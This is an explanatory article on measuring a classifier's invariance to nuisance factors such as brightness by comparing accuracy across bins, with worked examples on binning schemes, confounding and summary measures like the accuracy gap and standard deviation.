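# Measuring a classifier's invariance by its accuracy across bins of a nuisance factor

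## What does the test measure, and how is it run?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a program that reads traffic signs for a car should tell a 30 km/h limit from an 80 km/h limit whether the sign is in shade or full sun. Brightness is a nuisance factor here, which is a measurable property of the input that should not change the correct answer. To test whether such a factor affects a classifier, researchers often group test images by ranges of its value and compare how often the classifier is right in each range. If it is right about equally often on dim, middling and bright images, they conclude that it is invariant to brightness, meaning that brightness does not affect how well it works.

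The test needs a labelled test set and a way to measure the nuisance factor. A labelled test set is a collection of images that the classifier was not trained on, each marked with its correct class. The test doesn't need new photographs or access to the classifier's internals.

A real test set of this kind comes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, describe the benchmark's 51,840 images of signs in 43 classes, taken from about ten hours of daytime video shot from a car. The test set holds 12,630 of these images. They score a classifier by its accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly, and every mistake counts equally, however common the sign. They also note that images of a sign differ in illumination, weather, rotation and whether objects partly block the sign. Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring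 the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, use the term nuisance for changes like these, which leave the image's true label unchanged.

### The five steps

1. Choose the nuisance factor, in this case brightness.
2. Measure it on every test image. Paul and Burlina (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptation to Hidden Factors of Variation*, took the luminance of each traffic-sign image in CIELab, a colour system in which lightness is a coordinate of its own, and averaged it over the image.
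3. Cut the range of measured values into bins. Paul and Burlina used ten. The bins can each cover the same range of brightness (equal-width bins) or each hold the same number of images (equal-count bins).
4. Compute the accuracy in each bin separately.
5. Reduce the per-bin accuracies to a summary of their spread, most simply the highest minus the lowest.

Measuring the factor takes judgement because the images include background as well as the sign. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which hosts the benchmark, each image contains one sign with a 10% border around it. The border is at least five pixels wide, which is a good part of a small image. An average over the whole image therefore mixes the light on the sign with the light on whatever is behind it, so a shaded sign against a bright sky can end up in a bright bin.

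In symbols, let $x_i$ be the $i$-th test image, $y_i$ its correct class, $a_i$ its brightness and $f(x_i)$ the classifier's answer. Let $B_k$ be the $k$-th bin. The images whose brightness falls in $B_k$ form a subpopulation of the test set, and $n_k$ is their number. The per-bin accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,a_i \in B_k} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the term under the sum equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The accuracy gap is then

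$$\mathrm{Gap} = \max_k \mathrm{Acc}_k - \min_k \mathrm{Acc}_k .$$

Paul and Burlina use this as their measure of invariance. They also report the minimum accuracy to indicate worst-case performance.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 traffic-sign images. She orders them from darkest to brightest and cuts after every 200, which gives five equal-count bins. The classifier then does as follows (the figures are invented):

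| Bin | Images | Correct | Per-bin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (darkest) | 200 | 168 | 84% |
| 2 | 200 | 182 | 91% |
| 3 | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| 4 | 200 | 186 | 93% |
| 5 (brightest) | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| All images | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The overall accuracy is 90%, the accuracy gap is 94 − 84 = 10 percentage points, and the minimum accuracy is 84%. The overall accuracy doesn't show that the classifier makes 32 mistakes on the darkest 200 images and only 12 on the middle 200. It is an average of the per-bin accuracies, weighted by the number of images in each bin, so a classifier can do badly on a small bin without lowering it much. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example, in which a system gets all 90 test examples from one group right and all 10 from another wrong, and still scores 90%.

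### From the gap to a claim about invariance

Testers read a small accuracy gap between bins as a sign that the classifier is invariant to the factor, and a large gap as a sign that it isn't. Paul and Burlina explicitly define robustness as the invariance or insensitivity of a model's *performance* to variation in the data. But Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, call steady accuracy "robustness" and use "invariance" only for a network whose internal representation of an image does not change.

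Accuracy invariance means the share of right answers stays the same when the factor changes. According to *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022), a good classifier should have prediction invariance, which means its output for each individual input stays the same. The binned test also compares different images, such as dark photographs of some signs and bright photographs of others, whereas Fawzi and Frossard alter the same image many times and average the classifier's confidence in the correct class.

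Even when accuracy is the only concern, an accuracy gap between bins justifies a conclusion about the classifier only if the gap is larger than chance would produce, the bins differ only in the nuisance factor, and the bins are equally hard in principle.

**Chance.** Each per-bin accuracy is estimated from a limited number of images. With 200 images and a true accuracy of 90%, its standard error is about 2 points. Five bins that the classifier handled equally well would therefore still show a gap of about 5 points on average, which is the noise floor in this example. The observed gap of 10 points is well above that, but a gap of 4 points would not have been evidence of a real difference. With much smaller bins, sampling noise could hide even a real weakness on dark images.

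That calculation assumes the images are independent, but in the German benchmark they are not. Its compilers kept 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car drove past. The best entry in their competition, a committee of neural networks, labelled 99.46% of the test set correctly, making fewer than 70 errors. More than 15% of those errors came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign. The committee misclassified about half of the images of that sign, the ones so overexposed that the yellow centre had mostly disappeared. The committee may be weak on very bright images, but the evidence comes from one sign on one drive. Stallkamp and colleagues noted the same problem in their own test, which sorted the images into nine bins by sign size. The bins for large signs held few images, so misreading one physical sign could shift a bin's accuracy.

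**Other differences between the bins.** Accuracy can differ between bins because of another property that varies along with the one under test, which is called confounding. Suppose that brightness has no effect on the classifier, and that it gets 80% of speed-limit signs and 96% of all other signs right. If speed-limit signs make up 75% of the darkest bin and 12.5% of the middle bin, the darkest bin scores 84% and the middle bin 94%. The mix of signs causes the whole 10-point gap. Confounding can also hide a real effect of darkness. If the dark images mostly showed easy signs, the two effects could cancel out and leave a gap near zero.

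This problem also occurs in real data. In the size test on the German benchmark, the algorithms did worse again on the largest signs. Size alone wouldn't explain this, since a larger sign shows more detail. But a sign looks large when the car is close to it, and close signs move quickly across the frame, so the largest images are often blurred or show the sign twice. Stallkamp and colleagues suggest these defects as the likely reasons for the drop.

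The mix of classes has caused the same difficulty in medicine. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of clinical image classifiers ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across subgroups of patients. It cautions that part of this range may reflect how common the condition was, since the share of patients who had it varied from 0.08 to 0.61. Where 8% of patients have a condition, a classifier that always answered "healthy" would be right 92% of the time.

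Some bins may be harder than others because dark images may contain less information. The people who labelled the German benchmark worked from the original camera images, so a label can be correct even when the small picture clipped from the original is almost unreadable. If 24 of the 200 darkest images in the example are so dim that a 30 and an 80 look exactly alike, even the best possible classifier would have to guess on those 24. It would get about 12 of them right, so its expected accuracy in that bin could not exceed 94%. Some of the accuracy gap between bins would then be due to the images rather than the classifier.

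One rough check is to test people on the same images. In the size test, every algorithm did worst on the smallest signs, and so did the human participants. The best individual reached a perfect score only on signs above 45 pixels, and the average did so only above 75. This suggests that missing detail causes part of the algorithms' drop in accuracy on the smallest signs. The comparison isn't conclusive, because an algorithm can outperform people. The winning committee scored 99.46% overall, compared with 99.22% for the best person.

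The theory behind this comes from a fairness paper, *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), which splits the error in each group into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the available inputs. Bias arises when the chosen type of model cannot fit the group well, and variance arises when the result depends too much on the particular training examples. If the noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected errors on them only if it receives additional information or has more bias or variance than the best classifier. A developer who insists on a gap of zero between brightness levels may therefore get it by making the classifier worse on well-lit signs.

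Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They describe several ways data can differ between groups, such as in the inputs, in how common each class is, or in how the inputs relate to the class. Optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these cases, even with arbitrarily large data sets and models that fit the data well. More test images can therefore show whether a gap is due to chance, but they don't remove confounding or unequal difficulty.

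### The same arithmetic applied to people

When the bins are groups of people rather than levels of brightness, the procedure is a familiar kind of fairness test. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which compared three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Many people call such a comparison an audit, but Barocas and colleagues prefer "disaggregated evaluation", because an audit in other industries is an official examination that covers procedures and documents as well as outputs. They report that researchers have broken down the results of face-recognition systems by pose and lighting, as well as by race, gender and age, since the early 2000s. Fairness studies start from a protected attribute known in advance. Paul and Burlina present their method as,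 in a sense, generalising these studies to factors that nobody may have thought to list.

The two uses treat causes differently. A face-recognition system might do worse for one gender because it has trouble with hairstyles that are more common in that gender. Barocas and colleagues think it is still reasonable, as a normative matter, to attribute the disparity to gender, because the correlation between hairstyle and gender is not spurious. Someone testing for invariance can't attribute a gap to the nuisance factor in the same way. If the classifier does worse on dark images because of the signs they show, the gap is not evidence that it is sensitive to brightness.

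A continuous factor such as brightness also differs from a group label because its values have an order. The tester can therefore see that accuracy in the example rises towards the middle of the range and falls off at both ends, a pattern that fits under- and overexposure. The gap alone would not show this pattern, because it would be the same if the five accuracies were in any other order. Group labels can be contentious, but they usually come to the tester as categories, whereas brightness has no natural boundaries and someone has to decide where "dark" stops. Barocas and colleagues raise this problem for hair, asking how short it must be to count as short. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (2025) warns that dividing a continuous attribute poorly can magnify bias in later analysis.

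Fairness researchers have often reduced age to two groups, younger and older. *Fair Forests* (2017) instead trained decision trees to be fair with respect to age as a number. By the study's measures, these trees were fairer at every possible dividing age than trees trained on two age groups were at their one chosen dividing age. A comparison at a single cutoff leaves all other cutoffs untested, and a brightness test with five bins uses four cutoffs.

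## How are the bins formed, and how much does the choice matter?

A tester needs a value for the nuisance factor in every image before she can place any cutoffs. Errors in these values carry over into the bins, wherever she places the cutoffs.

### Measuring the factor

Paul and Burlina measured brightness in CIELab, a colour system that describes each pixel by its lightness $L^*$, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), its position $a^*$ between green and red, and its position $b^*$ between blue and yellow. They averaged brightness over the whole image, which ignores how the light is spread, so a sign half in deep shadow and half in glare can get the same value as an evenly lit sign that is much easier to read.

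Paul and Burlina measured size as the area of the box that marks the sign within each image, normalised to lie between 0 and 1. They don't state what they divided by. If they divided by the largest sign area in the data set, the value reflects how many pixels of the sign the camera recorded. If they divided by the area of the image, the value mostly reflects the border, and nearly all signs more than 50 pixels wide would have the same "size". With a 10% border on each side, a sign fills about 69% of its image whether it is 50 or 100 pixels wide. The share falls only for smaller signs, where the border stays at five pixels, so a 20-pixel sign fills 44%.

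Skin colour is harder to measure. A common choice is the individual typology angle (ITA), which combines lightness with the blue-yellow coordinate:

$$\mathrm{ITA} = \frac{180}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right).$$

A larger angle means lighter skin. Skin with $L^*=65$ and $b^*=15$ has an angle of 45°. But $L^*$ is measured from the photograph, so the angle also depends on the lighting. If dimmer light lowers $L^*$ to 54 and leaves $b^*$ at 15, the angle drops to about 15°. Paul and Burlina, who also tested a classifier on photographs of celebrities, divided the faces at 17°, so the dimmer light would move this face into the darker-skin group even though the person's skin hasn't changed.

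Random measurement errors put some images in the wrong bin, which usually makes the bins look more alike. The five brightness bins in the earlier example had accuracies of 84, 91, 94, 93 and 88%. Suppose that errors swap 40 images in each direction across every edge, and that the swapped images are typical of the bins they came from. The darkest bin then holds 160 of its own images and 40 from the next bin, so its accuracy becomes

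$$\frac{160\times 84\% + 40\times 91\%}{200} = 85.4\%.$$

The middle bin falls to 93.2%, and the accuracy gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.8, although the classifier's answers are the same.

Binning errors that are related to how hard an image is to classify can mislead the tester about where the classifier is weak, which is worse than flattening the differences between bins. If shaded signs in front of a bright sky land in the bright bins, and the classifier misreads them because of the shade, the tester will mistake a weakness on shaded signs for a weakness on bright images.

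Splitting an imprecise measurement into two wide groups, such as dark and bright, lowers its correlation with the unknown true values. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, make this point about medical research when they reject the argument that finer bins would claim too much precision for a rough measurement.

### Placing the edges

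If the factor's values run from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$ and there are $K$ equal-width bins, the upper edge of the $k$-th bin is

$$t_k = a_{\min} + \frac{k}{K}\,(a_{\max}-a_{\min}).$$

For equal-count bins, the tester sorts the $n$ values from lowest to highest, $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(n)}$, and uses the value at rank $kn/K$, rounded down, as the upper edge of bin $k$. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) describes the same two schemes for grouping predictions by a classifier's confidence, where they are called uniform and adaptive binning.

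The two schemes can reveal different weaknesses when the factor is unevenly distributed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 traffic signs are 15 to 215 pixels wide and most are small. The classifier gets 80% of the 200 smallest signs right, 60% of the 30 largest, which are blurred, and 96% of the rest.

| Bin | Equal-width: pixels | Signs | Accuracy | Equal-count: pixels | Signs | Accuracy |
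|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15–55 | 700 | 91% | 15–24 | 200 | 80% |
| 2 | 55–95 | 200 | 96% | 24–34 | 200 | 96% |
| 3 | 95–135 | 70 | 96% | 34–46 | 200 | 96% |
| 4 | 135–175 | 20 | 60% | 46–70 | 200 | 96% |
| 5 | 175–215 | 10 | 60% | 70–215 | 200 | 91% |

With equal-width bins, the accuracy gap is 36 points and the classifier seems to struggle with large signs. With equal-count bins, the gap is 16 points and it seems to struggle with small ones. Both weaknesses are real, but each choice of bins hides one of them. The first equal-width bin mixes the 200 smallest signs with 500 easier ones, and the last equal-count bin mixes the 30 blurred signs with 170 sharp ones.

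Equal-width bins treat equal steps of the factor as equally important, but which steps are equal depends on the unit. If the tester measured these signs by area instead of width, treating them as squares, her first equal-width bin would cover widths up to about 97 pixels and contain roughly 900 of the 1,000 signs. The bin edges also depend on the smallest and largest signs, so one unusually large sign would widen every bin.

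Equal-count bins don't change when the unit changes from width to area, because the order of the signs stays the same. They weight each range of values by how many test images fall in it. That is reasonable if the test set resembles the conditions of use, but less so if the tester is worried about rare conditions. Ties can make the counts unequal. If 300 of 1,000 images have exactly the same brightness, they must all go in the same bin.

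Bin edges taken from the data differ between data sets, which makes studies hard to compare. Royston and colleagues cite a review of breast cancer research that found 19 cutoffs for the S-phase fraction, the share of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. Ten of the studies used their own patients' median as the cutoff, and those medians ranged from 2.6% to 12.5%. A patient with 8% would have been "high" in some studies and "low" in others. Similarly, the darkest fifth of a daytime data set could be brighter than most images in a data set that includes night driving.

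*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) binned objects by their size percentile within their own class. A bus is usually larger than a bottle, so if all classes were ranked together, the smallest objects would mostly belong to certain classes. The paper measured size as the pixel area of the bounding box, the rectangle drawn tightly around an object, and found that using the box's height led to similar conclusions. The smallest 10% of each class are extra-small, the next 20% small, the next 40% medium, the next 20% large and the top 10% extra-large. Each bin therefore has the same mix of classes, so the mix can't cause a gap in accuracy between bins.

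This scheme assumes that detection depends on an object's size relative to its class. But an extra-small bus may cover more pixels than a large bottle, and a detector that needs a certain number of pixels would detect the bus more easily. A user therefore can't learn from the bins how many pixels the detector needs.

**Fixed thresholds.** The evaluation rules of COCO, a widely used collection of photographs for testing object detectors, define an object as small if its area is below 32 × 32 pixels (1,024), medium up to 96 × 96 pixels (9,216) and large above that. Using the same bin edges makes results from different studies easier to compare. However, some bins may hold few objects, and the thresholds are suitable only for images of similar resolution. Doubling an image's width and height turns a 30 × 30 object into a 60 × 60 one, which moves it from small to medium without adding any detail.

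The 17° threshold for skin colour is also fixed in advance. Paul and Burlina took it from an earlier study, which had found that it excluded almost all faces labelled "Pale Skin" in one data set. Dermatologists usually divide the angle into six groups, and 17° falls inside the tan group (10° to 28°). With only two groups, a face at 16° is placed with the darkest skin in the collection and a face at 18° with the lightest.

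**Steps along a latent variable.** A generative model makes new images from a list of input numbers, called latent variables. Paul and Burlina trained one so that ten of these variables each controlled some visible aspect of the image. They drew each variable uniformly between −2 and 2 and divided that range into ten bins, each 0.4 wide. Because the draws are uniform, the bins hold about the same number of images. The synthetic traffic-sign set was ten times as large as the real test set, so each bin held roughly 10,000 images, about as many as the whole real test set.

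A generator can produce many images even of rare conditions. But a latent variable has no physical unit, and a step from −2 to −1.6 may not change the image as much as a step from 0 to 0.4. Researchers also have to judge by eye what a variable controls, and Paul and Burlina write only that one "visually appears" to correspond to sign size. The test also assumes that a classifier treats synthetic images as it would treat real ones.

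Paul and Burlina report using "10 bins" for sign area and brightness in real images, but they don't give the bin edges or say how they chose them. With 10,112 test images of traffic signs, equal-count bins would hold about 1,011 images each. Equal-width bins could divide the images as unevenly as the bins in the size test by Stallkamp and colleagues. The accuracy gaps Paul and Burlina report for these factors could therefore mean quite different things depending on which kind of bin they used.

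### How different edges change the result

Hoiem and colleagues published scores for two object detectors, programs that find objects in a photograph and draw boxes around them. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine how many objects a detector finds with how many false alarms it raises. They are not accuracies, but they show what merging bins does. One detector was by Vedaldi and colleagues and the other by Felzenszwalb and colleagues. These are their scores on aeroplanes:

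| Size of aeroplane | Share of aeroplanes | Vedaldi detector | Felzenszwalb detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra-small | 10% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Small | 20% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 40% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Large | 20% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Extra-large | 10% | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The Vedaldi detector almost never finds the smallest aeroplanes. It scores highest on large ones, but its score falls by more than half on the largest. The difference between its best and worst bins is 0.74.

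Suppose that Hoiem and colleagues had used only two bins, a smaller half and a larger half. The scores can be estimated by averaging the five bins according to their shares and assuming that the medium group splits evenly:

$$\text{smaller half} \approx \frac{0.1(0.02)+0.2(0.35)+0.2(0.47)}{0.5} \approx 0.33,$$

$$\text{larger half} \approx \frac{0.2(0.47)+0.2(0.76)+0.1(0.35)}{0.5} \approx 0.56.$$

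The spread is now 0.23, less than a third of what it was, and the fall at the largest sizes has disappeared. The estimate is approximate because detection scores don't average exactly, but it should be close, since the same method gives 0.45 for all aeroplanes together, compared with the published overall score of 0.443.

If the two smallest groups were merged into one bin and the two largest into another, leaving three bins, the scores would be about 0.24, 0.47 and 0.62. The spread would be 0.38, and larger aeroplanes would still seem easier throughout.

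The choice of bins also changes how the detectors compare. With five bins, the Felzenszwalb detector has a spread of 0.64 and the Vedaldi detector 0.74, so the Felzenszwalb detector looks less sensitive to size. With two halves, the spreads are about 0.24 and 0.23, and the detectors look equally sensitive.

For accuracy, it is easy to prove that merging bins can never widen the gap. If two bins have $n_1$ and $n_2$ images, the accuracy of the merged bin is

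$$\frac{n_1\mathrm{Acc}_1+n_2\mathrm{Acc}_2}{n_1+n_2},$$

which always lies between $\mathrm{Acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_2$. Merging therefore can't raise the highest per-bin accuracy or lower the lowest. Conversely, a tester who splits her existing bins will find a gap that is at least as large as before, partly because finer bins reveal real variation and partly because smaller bins are noisier. Royston and colleagues make a related point about medicine: when risk rises steadily with a measurement, the apparent spread of risk grows with the number of groups. An accuracy gap from ten bins shouldn't be compared directly with one from five.

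Where the bin edges fall matters even when the number of edges is fixed. The next table splits the same aeroplanes at a single cutoff and gives the Vedaldi detector's approximate scores on either side.

| Cutoff | Score below | Score above | Above minus below |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the smallest 10% | 0.02 | 0.49 | +0.47 |
| After the smallest 30% | 0.24 | 0.54 | +0.30 |
| At the middle | 0.33 | 0.56 | +0.23 |
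| After the smallest 70% | 0.37 | 0.62 | +0.25 |
| After the smallest 90% | 0.46 | 0.35 | −0.11 |

A tester could conclude from one cutoff that the detector strongly prefers larger aeroplanes, and from another that it slightly prefers smaller ones.

### Cumulative thresholds

All the schemes so far put each object in exactly one bin. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (2010), instead used cumulative thresholds to analyze the effect of size. According to Hoiem and colleagues, they raised a minimum size step by step and scored the detectors each time on all the objects above it, ignoring the smaller ones. They concluded that detectors had a "limited preference for large objects".

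Hoiem and colleagues disagreed. Using separate bins, they found that size was the best single predictor of performance, although it accounted for only about 20% of the uncertainty about whether a detector would find an object. They attributed the earlier conclusion to the cumulative measure, which obscures some effects of size.

The aeroplane scores show how that can happen. The Vedaldi detector scored 0.02 on the smallest 10% of aeroplanes. A cumulative analysis would start at 0.45 for all aeroplanes and then produce the "score above" column of the last table, where leaving out the smallest 10% raises the score only to 0.49. This makes the effect look mild because the analysis never scores the smallest aeroplanes separately and counts them only as a tenth of the whole collection.

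The performance measure may have added to the problem. Everingham and colleagues used average precision, which tends to be lower when there are fewer objects to find. Raising the minimum size leaves fewer objects, which could offset some of the benefit of larger size. Hoiem and colleagues adjusted their scores for the number of objects.

Hoiem and colleagues have the stronger argument on whether size affects detection, because only separate bins show performance at each size. Cumulative scores are useful for measuring performance above a cutoff. If a car's software ignores every sign narrower than 30 pixels, for example, its developer needs the accuracy on all the remaining signs, which is the cumulative score at that threshold.

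### What binning loses

Binning a factor treats all images in a bin as having the same value, so an image just below an edge is grouped with those at the far end of its bin and separated from those just above the edge. In effect, this is a model in which accuracy is constant within each bin and jumps at the edges. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* points out that some analysts wrongly regard such grouping as "model-free".

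Medical researchers often divide patients into "high" and "low" groups on some measurement. Royston and colleagues report that if the measurement follows a normal distribution, splitting it at the median leaves 65% of the efficiency of an analysis that uses the full values, which is like throwing away about a third of the patients. For an exponential distribution, where most values are low and a few are very high, the efficiency falls to 48%. Using two groups also hides any curved relationship, such as when a classifier does worst on both very dark and very bright images.

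The loss shrinks quickly with more groups. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, say the loss can be quite small with four or five, though they still prefer to keep the full values. These results concern the power to detect a relation, so five bins could still miss a sharp drop in accuracy over a narrow range of the nuisance factor.

Coarse bins can change a study's conclusion. Royston and colleagues reanalysed a trial of the drug azathioprine in 207 patients with a liver disease. The treated and untreated patients differed slightly in bilirubin, a blood measurement that strongly predicts survival, so the analysis had to correct for it. When the researchers split bilirubin into two bins at its median, the estimated death rate with the drug was 0.76 times that without it, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). With four bins the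 ratio was 0.67 (p = 0.046), and with eight it was 0.58 (p = 0.009). Most methods that used the full values gave about 0.6, so even four bins had left some of the imbalance uncorrected. Similarly, a tester who corrects a brightness comparison for sign size could leave some of the effect of size in the result if her size bins are too coarse.

### Choosing edges after seeing the results

Since different bin edges give different gaps, a tester may be tempted to try several and keep the most striking result. Medical researchers have often done this, and they call the cutoff chosen this way the "optimal" cutpoint. According to Royston and colleagues, searching all possible cutoffs raises the false positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 25% and 50%. It also exaggerates the difference between the groups, and the chosen cutoff is unlikely to be the best in new data.

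They demonstrated this with age in the liver trial. The best cutoff was 45 years when they considered age alone and 65 when they adjusted for other factors. They then randomly split the patients in half, found the best cutoff in each half, and repeated this 50 times. In 41 of the 50 runs, the cutoff was around 52 years in one half and around 65 in the other, so a 60-year-old patient would have been classed as old in one half and young in the other.

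Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, considers three equal-sized groups a reasonable choice if the researcher decides on them without examining the data. In a binned accuracy test, it matters most that the researcher places the edges without looking at the classifier's mistakes. Equal-count edges depend on the brightness of the test images but not on whether the classifier was right, so they don't favour a large accuracy gap between bins.

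Some methods deliberately use the outcome to form the bins. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) proposes replacing predefined skin-colour groups with groups that each cover an unbroken range of skin colours and have a similar level of discrimination throughout. This is a sensible way to find where a classifier's behaviour changes, and it could reveal a problem that averaging over predefined groups would hide. But groups chosen for their differences will tend to show differences, so a tester should measure the gap on images not used to place the bin edges.

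### Evidence from calibration error

Research on calibration has examined the choice of bins more closely. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To check this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average absolute difference between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

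Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, calculated this error twice from the same answers by language models to multiple-choice questions, changing only the bin edges. The error for GPT-5.2 was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the figures were 0.115 and 0.078. The results differed because the models, asked for their confidence from 0 to 100, kept giving the same few round numbers, which left most equal-width bins nearly empty. When the models used a scale from 0 to 20, the errors from the two schemes differed by less than 0.01.

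The number of bins also mattered. In Dai and Wang's table, going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins raised the error for GPT-5.2 from 0.082 to 0.102, an increase of about 24%, although they give the difference as about 13% in the text. The ranking of the confidence scales stayed the same throughout, which suggests that changing the bins can change the error values without changing the ranking.

In other cases, rankings change with the number of bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared methods for correcting a network's confidence and measured how well their rankings agreed across different numbers of bins. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the average agreement was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins, so the paper recommends equal-count bins.

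There is no single right number of bins. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that too few bins can make the calibration error look smaller than it is, and that this happened with 15 bins. The error shrinks because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out, much as easy and hard aeroplanes did in the merged halves. More bins leave fewer answers in each, which makes the estimates less certain. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the error can also be overestimated, that the least biased number of bins depends on the number of examples, and that equal-count bins are generally less biased.

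These findings favour equal-count bins as a default for accuracy tests, but they don't transfer completely. Calibration error weights each bin by its size, so a bin with ten answers hardly affects it. The accuracy gap uses only the bins with the highest and lowest accuracy, regardless of their size, so it is probably more sensitive to the choice of bin edges.

### What to report

Medical researchers often don't explain why they chose their bins. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, a systematic review, found that 67 of 118 studies had divided at least one continuous measurement into categories, and 56 of those 67 gave no reason for their choice of categories. *Reporting Recommendations for Tumor Marker Prognostic Studies (REMARK)*, a guideline for cancer research, recommends in item 11 that researchers explain how they handled such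 measurements and chose any cutoffs.

Anyone reporting a binned accuracy test should state how they measured the factor, where the bin edges lie in the factor's units, and how many images each bin holds. For example, "mean $L^*$ over the whole image, five equal-count bins of 200 images, edges at 28, 39, 51 and 66" is enough for someone else to repeat the test or apply the same edges to another data set, while "five brightness bins" is not. They should also say why they chose those edges and whether they did so before seeing the accuracies.

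It should then give the per-bin accuracies under a second scheme. In the traffic-sign example, a developer who saw only equal-count bins would work on small signs and miss the blurred large ones, while one who saw only equal-width bins would work on large signs based on 30 images. With both sets of results and the counts, she could see both problems. She could also see that the one with small signs affects far more images, and that she needs more pictures of large signs to find out how serious the other one is.

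## How are the per-bin accuracies reduced to one number?

A test with ten bins gives ten accuracies. To compare several classifiers, a tester usually reduces each set to a single number. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of bias in speech systems, reports that researchers most often list a result for each group and leave the reader to combine them. The survey (2026) recommends explicit summary measures because they make studies easier to compare. The measures can disagree, however, as an example with invented figures shows. Two classifiers label the same 1,000 traffic signs, which fall into five equal-width brightness bins:

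| Bin | Images | A: correct | A: accuracy | B: correct | B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (darkest) | 20 | 10 | 50% | 18 | 90% |
| 2 | 180 | 171 | 95% | 162 | 90% |
| 3 | 400 | 384 | 96% | 384 | 96% |
| 4 | 300 | 285 | 95% | 270 | 90% |
| 5 (brightest) | 100 | 95 | 95% | 90 | 90% |
| All images | 1,000 | 945 | 94.5% | 924 | 92.4% |

Classifier A fails on half of the very dark signs, which are rare. Classifier B is slightly weak everywhere except in the middle bin.

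### Accuracy gap and minimum accuracy

The accuracy gap (best bin minus worst) and the minimum accuracy use only the extreme bins. Classifier A has a gap of 46 points and a minimum of 50%, while B has a gap of 6 points and a minimum of 90%. The gap is still regularly used. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyze retinal photographs, reports it for pairs of patient groups but cautions that such figures describe a difference and don't establish its cause.

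The gap between the best and worst bins can shrink because the worst bin improves or because the best bin gets worse. Minimum accuracy rises only if the worst bin improves. But it doesn't measure evenness, since a classifier that scores 84% in every bin has the same minimum as one that scores 84% in the darkest bin and 99% in the others. *TARA* (Paul, Hadzic and colleagues, 2020) connects minimum accuracy to the philosopher John Rawls's view that a fair society makes its least advantaged members as well off as possible.

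In one of their experiments, the minimum accuracy improved but the gap widened. They trained a network to predict from a survey of technology workers whether a person had sought treatment for a mental illness. When they added random noise to the network's outputs during training, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 55.8% for women and from 73.6% to about 79.9% for men, so the gap grew from 20.7 to 24.1 points. The figures for men are calculated from the published gaps. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) defines both measures and proposes an index of how far such measures contradict each other.

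### Standard deviation across bins

A standard deviation uses every bin. Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022), in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, weight each group by its number of images $n_k$:

$$\sigma_w = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k n_k\,(\mathrm{Acc}_k - \overline{\mathrm{Acc}})^2}{\sum_k n_k - 1}},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{Acc}}$ is the weighted mean, which equals the overall accuracy. This gives 6.4 points for classifier A and 2.9 for B. Because the formula squares the deviations, A's darkest bin accounts for 97% of the sum although it holds 2% of the images. The size of the bin still matters, though. If only 4 signs were very dark and the other 16 fell in the middle bin, with the same accuracy in each bin, A's standard deviation would drop to about 2.9 and match B's. Its gap would still be 46 points.

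Weighting by size suits Chiu and colleagues' data. They sorted the 20,000 small photographs in the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test sets into eight groups by background colour. The groups are very uneven. Of the 1,000 ships in the CIFAR-10 test set, 711 have a blue background and none has a red one.

They first computed one standard deviation over all combinations of class and colour, which mixes two kinds of difference. Suppose that a classifier gets 80% of cats and 98% of ships right whatever the background, and that there are equally many of each. The standard deviation is then 9 points although background colour has no effect. Their second measure, MacroStd, avoids this by computing the standard deviation within each of the $C$ classes before averaging:

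$$\sigma_{\mathrm{Macro}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\sigma_w^{(c)}\right)^2}.$$

For the cats and ships it equals zero. (Chiu and colleagues write that a high value suggests uneven performance across classes, but the formula removes exactly those differences.)

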